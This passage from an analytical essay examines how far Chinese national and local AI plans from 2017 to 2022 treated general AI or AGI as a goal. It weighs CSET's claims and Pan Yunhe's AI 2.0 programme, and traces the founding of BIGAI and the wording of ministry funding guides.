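Timing is a further problem. The researchers looked at papers from 2018 onward to capture work published after the plan, which the plan might have prompted. But they also cite their own 2020 study, which found 352 papers on similar topics with an average publication date of 2016, a year before the plan came out. They treat the two sets as consistent. If so, Chinese scientists were already doing this kind of research without the plan, and its continuation afterwards is weak evidence of a new state goal. An annual count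 of comparable papers from before and after 2017 would have been more useful.

The researchers saw some confirmation in the institutions. Of 20 organisations that they had marked as focused on AGI in a 2022 study, 17 appeared in the new set, with an average of 25.2 papers each, against 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. But part of the overlap comes from the search itself, because they had looked for scientists identified in their earlier work and had taken papers from the websites of Chinese AI institutes.

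Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018, is among the most frequent authors in the set, with at least seven papers. This suggests that people doing the kind of work CSET had in mind could reach the country's top leaders. But Gao is known for computer vision, pattern recognition and video coding, and he has published more than 1,000 papers. His presence on the list may reflect the breadth of the categories more than any plan to build AGI.

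Spending would be a better test of state intent, and what is known of it does not suggest an AGI programme. The science ministry's 2018 project guide offered no money for work labelled general AI. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer, the sceptic puts spending on the AI "megaproject" at only $300 million and describes it as a way of funding dozens of small research projects. That pattern is consistent with broad support for the field and hard to reconcile with a concentrated attempt to build one kind of machine.

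The CSET researchers reply in part that states do not publish their strategic research, so the scientific record may be incomplete. That is true, but neither side can observe a secret programme, so it cannot count as evidence that AGI was the goal or that it was not.

### The case that the plan had no AGI goal

Contrary to CSET, one article denies in its title that the 2017 plan had AGI as a goal. A commenter cites it in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a LessWrong discussion of the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. According to the commenter, the article argues that the plan's term 通用人工智能 is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" than as AGI. The commenter finds the argument compelling, but later calls the phrase "genuinely ambiguous" and, taking the article into account, thinks it could refer to something like AGI.

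The translation does not settle this dispute. Even if the drafters meant human-level AI in that one line of Box 1, they only listed it as a research topic. They also could have pursued AGI implicitly without using the term. A good argument against an AGI goal therefore has to be based on the rest of the plan.

The plan's drafters usually gave a date or an amount of money when they wanted a definite result, and they described uses in detail. They asked for smart fish farms, software to help courts analyse evidence, robots that work with surgeons, and companion assistants for old people. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* reports that one reading of the plan among its translators was as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot" (a huge effort directed at a single spectacular goal).

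The research arrangements, which the drafters called "1+N", support the same conclusion. The "1" was the new national AI project, and the "N" were AI projects within existing state programmes, including those on chips, brain science, quantum computing and robots. A programme for a deep-sea station was also to try out AI. This spread the work across many programmes that had their own purposes.

Hannas and Chang could answer that a government that thought AGI was distant would behave this way, funding the parts and collecting the economic benefits while it waited. The drafters did want to prepare for research that might change the "paradigm" of AI. They also promised to support original work that went against the scientific consensus, and encouraged scientists to explore freely. A researcher who wanted to build AGI could have found encouragement in those lines.

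But this answer would fit almost any large AI plan. A government interested only in better factories and hospitals would also fund research on perception, reasoning and learning, because factories and hospitals need them. Evidence that the plan pursued AGI would be a goal that only a government seeking AGI had reason to write, such as a target for how many different tasks a single system should master. The 2017 plan contains no such goal. Some officials in the State Council or the science ministry may still have hoped for AGI but left it out because it seemed distant or doubtful and others would judge them by the plan.

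Whether CSET's claim is right therefore depends on how general AI is defined. If it means only broadly capable software that can handle new situations, as Hannas and colleagues defined it in 2022, then the drafters did pursue something like it when they asked for strong generalisation and autonomous learning. Even then, the 2023 study would be wrong to say that they had named it as a key to dominating world AI. If general AI means AGI, the best evidence in the plan that they pursued it is a clause about people and machines working together and half a sentence in a paragraph on chips.

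## Why did the early plans give the term so little room?

Nobody who drafted the 2017 plan seems to have explained in public why it gave general AI a single line, and no official seems to have explained why the ministries then left the term out. Some participants have since written about the plan, including Wu, Lu and Zhu (2020), who introduced it in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* as experts involved in its various stages. But no evidence has come to light that anyone deliberately chose to limit or omit the term. Every explanation is therefore an inference from the finished texts and from what scientists and officials were writing around the same time.

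A good inference has to fit both the single mention of the term and its absence elsewhere. Evidence from before July 2017 should count for more than evidence from 2018, because people writing in 2018 already had the plan to refer to.

### The drafters already had a programme

Before the State Council released its plan, Chinese engineers were promoting a programme called "AI 2.0". Its leading advocate was Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The academy ran a major consulting project, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China", and Pan presents the results in a book.

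Seven months before the 2017 plan came out, Pan (2016) argued in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* that AI's past failures came from a poor fit between the technology and the information available to it. Japan's "fifth-generation" computer project, begun in 1982, aimed at a machine that could draw inferences on 1,000 parallel processors. By 1992 it had spent $850 million without solving the key technical problems. Cyc, an encyclopaedia of common sense that researchers began writing by hand in 1984, was an attempt at human-level inference, but search engines and big data overtook it. Both projects had aimed at something like general reasoning. Pan concluded that the information environment and society's needs drive AI more strongly than research does.

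He also thought that the field's goals had already shifted from simulating human intelligence on a computer to building hybrid systems of people and machines, organising crowds to work together over networks, and developing larger systems such as "intelligent cities". Pan still called simulation important, but he contrasted it with hybrid systems in which "1 + 1 > 2". A single machine with the full range of human abilities would have fit poorly at the centre of this programme.

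Pan recommended five research directions for China, and all five are in the 2017 plan:

| Pan's direction | What he wanted from it | Where the plan has it as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | Turning data into knowledge, and knowledge into intelligent behaviour | 2020 |
| Cross-media intelligence | Learning and reasoning across language, images and sound | 2020 |
| Crowd intelligence ("swarm intelligence" in DigiChina's translation) | Organising large numbers of people and machines over the internet | 2020 and 2030 |
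| Hybrid intelligence | People and machines solving problems together | 2020 and 2030 |
| Autonomous systems | Driverless vehicles, service robots and smart factories | 2020 and 2030 |

The same five directions make up the plan's whole group of theories with "clear application goals". The plan's title also matches Pan's definition of AI 2.0 as "the new generation of AI". On 29 June 2017, nine days before the State Council completed the text, he gave a talk on China's new generation of AI at a congress in Tianjin. *How does AI reshape the world?* (Liu, 2017) reports that he spoke of using a high level of AI and automation for social development. That November the science ministry announced a committee of 27 people, headed by Pan, to advise on carrying out the plan, as CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* records. Five matching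 directions are hard to explain by chance, and the science ministry, which had pushed for the plan, needed scientific content from somewhere, though none of this proves that Pan wrote any particular sentence.

Pan's paper may also account for the one line on general AI. He wanted machine learning that combined data with knowledge and was "both explainable and more general". In Box 1 of the plan, the entry on big-data intelligence begins with methods that combine data and knowledge and ends with data-driven models of general AI. If a drafter was expanding on Pan's phrase, the line meant methods that carry over from one problem to the next, which would explain why it is under big data rather than beside brain-inspired computing. This is speculative, since "more general" is a common goal for algorithms.

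The programme continued to shape funding recommendations after the drafting ended. In December 2017 the National Natural Science Foundation held a forum in Changsha for 54 experts from 34 institutions, along with some twenty younger scholars. The resulting paper, Wu, Pan and colleagues' *人工智能的回顾与展望* (2018), describes AI as moving in Pan's five directions and recommends 19 topics for funding over the next five years, none of which is general AI. The closest are a theory of how a computer could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and visual learning that can apply what it has learned to new cases. Four of the 19 concern industries such as steel and chemicals. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in October 2018, co-wrote the paper, so he may well have described AI to the leadership in similar terms.

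Two years later the science ministry still organised its main AI project around the same five directions, according to its call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*.

AI 2.0 explains a good deal of what the drafters put into the plan, but less of what they left out. They added to Pan's list, giving quantum computing, for example, its own heading. They could have done the same for general AI, so there must have been some further reason they didn't, perhaps only that nobody asked for it.

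### Scientists expected a long wait

Pan's paper suggests one reason. He thought machines might surpass people in specialised fields, but that surpassing them in general intelligence was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years". AI as a field was then 60 years old. He opens his passage on hybrid intelligence with this forecast and uses it to argue for combining people and machines.

Other scientists agreed that the wait would be long. Soon after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, Deng Zhidong, a professor at Tsinghua University, published advice on national policy in *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016). He called talk of strong AI, human extinction and the "singularity" (a point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours) sensational. People and animals learn most of what they know without labelled examples, and he thought AI had made slow progress on this kind of learning, partly because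 brain science had no good model of it.

Deng nonetheless wanted the government to draw up a single national design for AI and pursue it with the determination that had given China the atomic bomb and its first satellite. He called for Chinese versions of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Los Alamos laboratory. The aim was to develop vision, speech, text, medical and financial systems, along with the chips and data behind them. His article shows that a Chinese scientist in 2016 could want a crash programme in AI without wanting one in AGI, so the plan's grand tone is poor evidence of a hidden AGI goal.

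In January 2018 a think tank under the industry ministry published a white paper on technical standards for AI, *人工智能标准化白皮书* (2018). Thirty organisations wrote it, including Tsinghua, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. The preface, which is also available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, repeats Pan's account of the field's changing goals almost word for word. (It has AI's old goal as simulating "artificial intelligence" on a computer, apparently a slip for "human intelligence".)

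The white paper divided AI into weak and strong. It classed every existing system as weak AI, which performs particular functions and only appears intelligent. Strong AI can really think, and people who believe in it hold that such a machine would have perception and self-awareness. The white paper then used "general AI" (通用人工智能), "strong AI" and "human-like intelligence" as names for AI that reaches the human level, adapts to challenges in its surroundings and is aware of itself. This definition is more demanding than the usual meaning of AGI, which does not require self-awareness. It also brought in an old philosophical dispute about minds, as the white paper acknowledged.

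They saw almost no progress towards strong AI. They described a mainstream view that bigger computers and more data would bring only quantitative change, and that nobody could build strong AI before people understood how intelligence works. Most brain scientists, they said, expected this understanding to take hundreds or thousands of years, if it ever came.

But the white paper is less pessimistic than those figures suggest. It also describes a different route, "emulationism" (仿真主义), in which engineers would map the structure of the brain with better instruments, build a device that copies it, and then train the device, without first having to understand how the brain works. The paper describes this as very difficult but possible within decades. At least some people close to the industry ministry therefore thought that brain-like hardware could lead to general AI in their own lifetimes, so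 it would be too strong to claim that Chinese experts had dismissed the idea.

Wu, Pan and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. They assumed about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections and firing ten times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ signals a second. If simulating each signal takes 100 calculations, the whole brain needs 10¹⁸ calculations a second, about 18 times the maximum speed of the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 (5.5 × 10¹⁶). That gap alone would not justify a wait of 60 years. They were more worried that nobody understood how thought arises from the brain's changing activity.

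Senior officials heard a similar message in autumn 2018. Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a professor of computer vision, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions. The lecture mentions a letter that Xi Jinping sent to a conference on 17 September, and DigiChina published a translation of the lecture on 29 November, so Tan spoke between those dates.

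In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) told the legislators that specialised AI had made major breakthroughs while general AI was "still in its starting phase". He said AI systems had IQ but no emotional intelligence, and were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. He listed the belief that general intelligence would arrive very quickly as one of the public's excessive expectations.

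Tan called human-level intelligence across the board the "grand ultimate goal" of AI, but he said planners should set staged goals that suited the current level of science and the economy. Early researchers had promised too much and failed, and he blamed several of AI's downturns on unrealistic goals. He thought China risked repeating this because local governments and investors had rushed into AI after AlphaGo's win and some organisations were hyping it for gain. An official who accepted this argument would have left AGI off the list of targets even if he wanted it badly.

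Tan nevertheless called the move from specialised to general AI an "inevitable trend" of the next generation, and mentioned that Microsoft had set up a general AI laboratory with over 100 scientists in July 2017. He also counted high-quality papers on a handful of frontier topics, including general intelligence, and found 1,325 from the United States and 248 from China.

Tan and Pan therefore had different reasons for keeping AGI out of a plan. Tan thought it was the right goal but too far away, while Pan thought having computers and people work together was a better goal, however close AGI was. Either reason would have led to the same plan in 2017, but they would lead to different policies once general AI started to look close. If Tan's reason mattered more, we would expect officials to adopt the term once scientists changed their forecasts, but if Pan's did, we would expect them to keep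 talking about hybrids and applications.

The evidence for scientific pessimism is good, and the two earliest items, from Pan and Deng, predate the plan. But it comes from a handful of prominent people rather than a survey of the field. Some Chinese researchers were more hopeful. The national deep-learning laboratory led by Baidu, for example, announced a platform for general AI in 2017. Remoteness also cannot fully explain why the plans said so little about general AI, because a government can name a goal and say that it is distant, as Tan did in his lecture.

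### Ministries wanted results they could check

Chinese officials usually carry out a plan by turning it into targets. A ministry can check whether a system recognises 90% of faces, but in 2017 it would have had no agreed way to measure a laboratory's progress towards AGI. On this view, the plans gave the term little room because it was hard to turn into targets, and what anyone thought about human-level machines hardly mattered.

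The theory fits the ministries' own documents well. Besides its percentage targets for faces and speech, the industry ministry wanted systems by 2020 that could help diagnose typical diseases of the brain, lungs, eyes, bones and heart, according to SESEC's *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021). In its 2018 draft guide, China's Ministry of Science and Technology also told applicants for three-year basic research projects to propose specific indicators by which officials could assess the projects. Few scientists would have committed to such an indicator for general AI within three years.

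The explanation that the term was too vague fits the State Council's plan much less well, because the drafters included other vague goals. They wanted "major breakthroughs" in brain-inspired intelligence by 2030 but gave no way of recognising one. Much of the plan is just as vague, including much of Box 1.

The ministries also set numerical targets for vague subjects when they wanted to fund them. In the 2020 call, a project on brain-inspired networks had to build a model with at least a million artificial neurons and cut the labelled data it needed by an order of magnitude. Officials could have set similar targets for general AI without much difficulty, such as a single system that learned 50 different tasks or mastered a new task from ten examples. Nobody seems to have tried, so the shortage of measures was probably as much a result of low interest as a cause of it.

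### What Washington wrote about general AI

Perhaps governments in general ignored AGI at the time, not only China's. The best comparison is with two documents that the US National Science and Technology Council published in October 2016, nine months before the Chinese plan. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was a public report on AI policy, and *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) was a plan for federal research.

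In its public report, the White House team defined general AI, also called AGI, as a "notional future AI system" at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quoted the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The team saw a "broad chasm" between general AI and the narrow AI of the day, and said that decades of attempts to reach it by extending narrow systems had made little headway. They agreed with private-sector experts that it was at least decades away, but still recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and on how to manage the challenges these might bring.

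This shows that American officials shared Chinese scientists' pessimism. The agreement is not wholly independent, because the Chinese standardisation white paper cited the American committee when it put strong AI decades away. It also reported that Pan had reviewed other countries' AI strategies in his Tianjin talk, starting with the White House report. He knew of that report before the State Council completed its plan, and others who advised the drafters presumably did too.

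But the comparison undermines the claim that the term was marginal everywhere. American officials defined general AI and explained why they thought it was distant, while the Chinese drafters used the term once without explaining it. The type of document could account for the difference, since a public report of conclusions has room for definitions and a State Council notice is mainly a set of instructions.

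The contrast with the American research plan is harder to explain by genre, because that plan served much the same purpose as Box 1. Tan told the legislators that it contained "an emphasis on researching general AI". He was using the American plan to show that foreign rivals were moving toward general AI, so he had some reason to exaggerate the emphasis. Even so, Tan was a leading Chinese scientist, and a year after the Chinese plan he believed that Washington had given general AI more attention than "marginal" suggests.

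Two documents from one country cannot show what governments everywhere did. According to the white paper, Pan's talk also covered Britain's report on AI in decision-making and France's national strategy, and a proper comparison would need to include both. Even if other governments did neglect AGI, that would explain little by itself, suggesting only that China's silence needs no explanation specific to China.

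### Fear of alarming other countries

The plan's drafters do not seem to have worried about provoking Washington, which counts against another suggestion, that Beijing wanted AGI and kept quiet for that reason. They openly aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. Creemers and colleagues also found in the plan a strategy for sharing advances between civilian and military users, with AI supporting command decisions and defence equipment. The drafters encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign firms and supported recruiting talent from abroad, which the same analysts expected to cause friction.

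A reference to AGI would not have alarmed foreign readers much more. An editor trying to calm them would first have cut the passages on defence and world leadership. The White House had just said that general AI was decades away, so an American official who saw the term in a Chinese plan could easily have taken it for science fiction.

There is some evidence that Chinese experts worried about an arms race. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, reported that a Chinese government research academy had urged Beijing in September 2018 to avoid one in AI. At a private meeting, a senior scholar from a Chinese military think tank also voiced support for something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. But these remarks came more than a year after the plan and concerned weapons. No one has produced evidence that the worry extended to general AI or influenced the plan's wording.

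Chinese institutions used the term in public. The State Council printed it in its gazette, writers from thirty organisations defined it in a white paper under the guidance of the national standards authority, and the legislature then invited a scientist to explain it. Supporters of the concealment explanation could reply that successful concealment leaves no trace, but it should at least have removed the term from Box 1 and kept institutions from using it publicly.

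### The wish for controllable AI

The plan's drafters wanted AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way, in Creemers and colleagues' translation. Xi also called for its "healthy development" at the 2018 study session, according to the title of DigiChina's translation. A machine as capable as a person might meet none of these goals, so leaders could have avoided the term because they did not want AGI.

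One problem with this argument is that "controllable" in Chinese technology policy often means free of dependence on foreigners. Tan used it in that sense when he called for an "independent and controllable" system of innovation and gave the American ban on the telecoms company ZTE as the reason. A planner who wanted controllable AI in this sense would have been thinking about chips and software, and might have wanted home-grown AGI very much.

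Tan also used the word in the other sense, for AI that stays within safe limits. In the same lecture, he presented general AI as the field's inevitable next step, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two ideas. He listed the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years as a popular misconception. If leaders typically heard such views from their scientists, they had little reason to fear AGI in 2017 or 2018.

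If officials had said little about general AI because they feared it, the plan would probably also contain warnings. Officials who worry about a technology usually order studies of its risks or restrict it, and the plan does neither for general AI. The drafters' call for international research on "robot alienation" may reflect such a fear, but it would draw attention to the subject rather than keep it quiet.

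A milder version of the argument is more plausible. The white paper tied general AI to self-aware machines and to a philosophical dispute about thought and consciousness. If officials made the same association, they may have found the term embarrassing in a document about factories and hospitals. That would explain why the ministries avoided it while writing freely about machines that reason. No direct evidence supports this version either, and the white paper came out after the plan.

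### Which explanations have the most support

The drafters' commitment to AI 2.0 is the best-supported explanation. It is the only one that can be traced in documents from before the plan into the plan's structure, through Pan, who then headed the plan's advisory committee. Pessimism about general AI is a close second, and the two are hard to separate because Pan held both views and used one to argue for the other. Together they also fit the single mention of the term, as a research topic given one line in a programme about something else.

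The need for measurable results ranks third among the explanations. It probably did affect the ministries' documents of 2017 and 2018, but it cannot explain why a State Council plan full of goals that nobody could measure gave the term so little room. The idea that governments everywhere neglected AGI ranks fourth. It is half true of the United States and does little to explain why the neglect occurred. The evidence that the drafters wanted controllable AI is weak at best. The evidence that they feared alarming foreigners is weakest, since they did so many things in public that were more alarming.

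Most of this ranking rests on published work by scientists, who had reasons to write as they did and may not have decided the wording. Internal documents would be far better evidence, especially the successive drafts of Box 1 and the ministries' comments on them. If an early draft gave general AI a heading and the science ministry's experts cut it down, scientific doubt would be the likely cause. A request from the finance or planning authorities for firmer indicators would support the explanation that the plans needed measurable results. Comments from diplomats or security officials could strengthen either of the two weakest explanations. If the line was in the first draft and nobody commented on it, there was no decision to explain.

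Two other records would help. One is whatever the Chinese Academy of Engineering's AI 2.0 project submitted to the government, which would show whether Pan's colleagues considered a general AI direction and rejected it. The other is the internal implementation plan for the major AI project, which the science ministry's 2018 draft guide cites as the source of its goals.

Interviews could fill some of the gaps, and several participants, including Pan and Wu Fei, are easy to identify. But an interviewer would be asking them about a phrase of fewer than twenty characters from 2017, and general AI has since become a familiar subject. They might sincerely remember an interest in AGI, or a caution about it, that they did not have at the time. It would be wiser to ask first how Box 1 was put together and who supplied the entry on big data, and only then to show them the phrase.

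## Who used the term between 2019 and 2022?

In autumn 2019, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science, told an event on Beijing's new AI pilot zone that strong AI, or machines that reason like people, was "still rather remote", according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Most applications used weak AI, he said. He added that some people underrated AI because they judged its future by its present state, while others thought strong AI was about to arrive and were afraid of it.

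Less than a year later, Li's ministry was backing a Beijing institute with general AI in its name. By mid-2021 two universities had named classes after general AI, and a development zone in Wuhan had joined a project to build a general AI platform. The term appeared later in government plans.

### The founding of BIGAI

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯) founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (北京通用人工智能研究院, or BIGAI) and became its director. He had earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996, worked at Brown and Stanford, and spent years at the University of California, Los Angeles. His main field was computer vision, which tries to get machines to interpret images. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that he received many grants from defence-oriented government agencies while in the United States.

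BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) dates his return to September 2020 and calls him a "strategic scientist", but Zhu gave the month as October in an interview with the science newspaper Chongqing Keji Bao (2021). Peking University's *Professor Zhu Song-Chun appointed dean of PKU Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that he attended a working conference as the new dean on 24 September, so he had taken up a Chinese post by then.

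Beijing's party committee and city government guided and supported BIGAI's creation, the science and education ministries jointly backed it, and Peking and Tsinghua universities became its partners, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Zhu became a professor at both universities. Hannas and colleagues date the founding to September 2020 but note that BIGAI was still advertising for staff in early 2021, so at first it was more a plan than a working laboratory. It later had room for 1,000 staff and recruited about 30 leading scientists who had trained at American and British universities, according to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*.

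BIGAI describes its mission as pursuing a unified theory of AI, creating "general intelligent agents" (通用智能体) and improving human well-being. An agent here is a system that acts on its own to reach goals. The Jamestown article adds that BIGAI's agents were to have the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is much closer to AGI than the 2017 plan's line on general AI. CSET considers BIGAI the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission.

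Zhu wanted to reach this goal without the enormous datasets behind today's language models. He had helped start the data-driven approach by building an early large collection of labelled images in 2005, but came to think that data alone could not produce real intelligence. He compares language models to parrots, which can imitate many words, and the AI he wants to crows, which can achieve goals of their own in the real world. His slogan is "small data, big task", meaning that an agent should learn from few examples and handle many tasks, helped by common sense about the physical world and the rules for living in it.

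BIGAI therefore does not look like a way of carrying out the 2017 plan. The plan's one line on general AI asked for "data-driven" mathematical models and theories, while Zhu set up his institute partly as an alternative to data-driven AI. The city and the ministries more likely wanted to attract a famous scientist and accepted the programme he brought with him, although no record of their reasons has been found.

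Zhu turned to teaching almost at once. On 25 April 2021, Peking University's president announced that his university and Tsinghua had set up "general AI experimental classes" (通用人工智能实验班), both under Zhu. Peking University's *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！* reports that its own class had already started that spring and that Tsinghua was recruiting students for its class. Zhu had seen the transcripts of many Chinese students who applied to work with him in America. He told *Chongqing Keji Bao* that their universities treated AI as a mere field of application and usually gave it only 10–15% of the curriculum. He thought China could not rely on foreign recruitment to win the international competition in AI.

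The classes show that two of China's leading state universities were willing to use the term publicly by early 2021. They are weaker evidence of a national goal, since a university can name a class after a subject on which the government has no policy.

### Zhu's appeal to the political advisory body

Zhu made his best-known attempt to influence national policy in March 2023. He proposed that China raise general AI to the level of a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite", according to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. The phrase refers to the Mao-era programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Zhu expected general AI to be the strategic high ground of international competition for the next ten to twenty years, and compared its influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. He is a member of the National Committee of the Chinese People's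 Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that meets each March alongside the legislature and was then starting a new five-year term. Its members can submit proposals, but these do not bind the government.

Deng Zhidong had cited the same history in 2016, but to argue for specialised systems. Zhu wanted the effort to aim for general AI. If national leaders had already adopted that goal in 2020, he would have had little reason to ask them for it more than two years later.

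A year later, on 10 March 2024, he told reporters on the sidelines of the CPPCC session that AGI was a typical example of "new quality productive forces", the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported. The phrase is the leadership's term for growth based on advanced technology. He also promoted BIGAI's AGI "child", a virtual girl called Tongtong. These were remarks rather than a proposal. By then the city was promoting his work too, and its government work report for 2024 mentioned Tongtong, according to BIGAI's brochure.

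### A company and a development zone

The e-commerce company Alibaba announced a similar ambition in June 2021. According to a 2022 survey by Hannas and colleagues, its research arm, the DAMO Academy, presented a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and said it wanted this to become the world's leading general AI model. Alibaba's phrase was 通用性的人工智能, roughly "AI with generality". The particle 的 makes this a description rather than the fixed term 通用人工智能, so a search for the fixed term would miss it.

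A stronger case for early government use comes from Wuhan. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced a plan for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" (武汉通用人工智能平台). According to Hannas, Chang and Chou, the partners wanted it to be a basis for "autonomously controllable" general AI, probably meaning independent of foreign suppliers. The partners used the fixed term for an aim, and one of them, the development zone, was part of local government.

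The partners' immediate aim was to bring AI into Wuhan's industry, science and commerce. A computing centre opened in the zone that month with a capacity of 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and by December 2022 it had more than 80 industrial partners. A platform that offers AI services to many kinds of company is "general" in the sense of general-purpose, whether or not anyone expects it to lead to human-level AI.

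Zhu's circle arrived in Wuhan in November 2022, when Peking University led the creation of an AI institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. Its mission was to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of many interacting AI agents where officials could try out decisions before making them. Hannas and colleagues think BIGAI's rise "almost certainly" turned the earlier industrial project into a programme for running a whole city with AGI. But the detailed descriptions of the simulator they quote date from 2024 and 2025, after national leaders had taken up general AI, so they are poor evidence of what anyone in Wuhan's government wanted in 2021 or 2022.

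### The plans of 2021

The national 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021 would be the most important place to find the term. The Jamestown article collects official references to general AI but cites none from that plan, and none from Shenzhen or Wuhan in these years. Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the 2017 plan and the documents that followed it "rarely mention general systems". This suggests little official interest but does not prove that the term was absent from any particular text.

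The record is clearer for Beijing, where officials had the most reason to use the term. On 11 August 2021, eleven months after BIGAI's founding, the city government issued a plan for its high-technology industries up to 2025, *北京市“十四五”时期高精尖产业发展规划* (2021). The plan does not contain 通用人工智能 or mention BIGAI, although it names an older laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as one that would help put ethical standards into practice.

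The city's ambitions for AI were otherwise high. The drafters wanted a national centre for frontier AI research, a platform for training very large models, and about three leading AI companies at the level of 100 billion yuan. They hoped the city would be among the world's best in brain-inspired models, explainable AI and two other research directions. A separate passage lists "future frontier" industries for early investment, including quantum information, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces. General AI would have been an obvious addition to that list if the city had seen it as a goal.

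Two phrases in the plan come close to the term. One is "general intelligent system platform" (通用智能系统平台), which the plan lists among new facilities for computing power. The other is "underlying, general AI technology" (底层通用的人工智能技术), which a platform combining data, algorithms and computing power would provide for the city's digital services. Both describe shared infrastructure. The second again has the particle 的 and refers to technology that many users can build on, not machines with human abilities.

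Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission was bolder in the AI industry plan it issued in December 2021, *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021). In a section on trends up to 2025, the commission predicted that algorithms would keep improving quickly and "may approach general intelligence" (有望接近通用智能). Although "approach" is vague, this was a marked change from Pan Yunhe's 60-year forecast in 2016.

The document did not turn the prediction into a goal. Its targets for 2025 were an AI industry worth 400 billion yuan, 300,000 people working in AI and 100 detailed examples of its use. The research tasks that follow include "general technologies" (通用技术), which the document explains as language processing, computer vision and speech recognition. For 2035, it aimed to integrate "ubiquitous, collective and all-capable" AI deeply with the city's development. "All-capable" (全能) could be read as AGI, but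 the document did not define the term or attach any research to it.

Shanghai's plan suggests that scientific optimism alone was not enough to change policy. Its drafters expected rapid progress, yet they set their targets for industry, jobs and applications. If officials had left general AI out of earlier plans only because they thought it was remote, these drafters should have been among the first to make it a target. However, a city department responsible for industry may have considered basic research to be someone else's job.

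### Was 2020 a turning point?

In a Jamestown article, Matthew Johnson claims that local governments piloted AGI initiatives "beginning in 2020". The article's summary makes the broader claim that Beijing "and other provinces" started to build AGI into local initiatives that year. The only evidence the article gives from 2020 is the founding of BIGAI. Its next local example is the measures Beijing issued in May 2023, and its first example from another province dates from December 2023. Johnson himself describes the Beijing measures as the first systematic policy document below national level to treat AGI as an achievable objective.

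BIGAI is a reasonable starting point for arguing that Chinese officials took AGI seriously before ChatGPT. City leaders and two ministries supported the institute, whose purpose was plain from its name, and public backing for a laboratory is a more serious commitment than a phrase in a list of research topics.

But a government can support an institute without adopting its goal, just as officials fund centres for astronomy and ancient history without making them national priorities. If general AI had been a policy goal, the city government would have told its other departments to act on it, and the industry plan of August 2021 was a natural place for such an instruction. The plural "local governments" is also wrong for 2020. The claim would be fairer for 2021 if it included the Wuhan platform, which Johnson does not mention, but it would still rest on one institute and one industrial project.

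### The first sign in a funding guide

The annual call for AI research proposals from China's Ministry of Science and Technology is better evidence of a shift in national policy. The call issued in August 2022, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), invited research on basic theory, algorithms, chips and computing architectures "directed towards more general AI" (面向更为通用的人工智能). The ministry set aside 40 million yuan for up to eight of these projects, out of 472 million yuan for the whole call.

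In Chinese, "more general" could also describe the basic theory rather than the AI, an ambiguity similar to the one in the 2017 plan. The verb 面向 ("directed towards") favours applying it to the AI, because the verb needs a goal, and "more general AI" is a better goal than a list of theories and chips. On that reading, the state was funding research whose stated aim was more general AI, which it had not done in the 2018 guide.

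The phrase "more general AI" also survived consultation, unlike "general intelligence" in the 2018 draft. It was already in the consultation draft that China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued in May 2022, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议*.

The commitment was still small. The money was for young scientists, with an age limit of 38 for men and 40 for women, and no project could receive more than 5 million yuan. Applicants could choose parts of the topic, so a team might have won a grant for designing chips without working on general AI. The ministry told applicants to propose tangible, specific indicators but set none itself. It gave precise targets for most other tasks, including the number of containers each crane at an automated port should move in a day. The guide's overall aim still followed Pan's five directions.

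Another task in the guide may have mattered more in practice. The ministry offered to support up to eight one-year projects on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. It wanted models with "broad cognitive ability" and markedly better generality, and the capacity to train deep models with more than 100 billion parameters. These calls came out about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted Chinese science officials to start moving towards more general systems.

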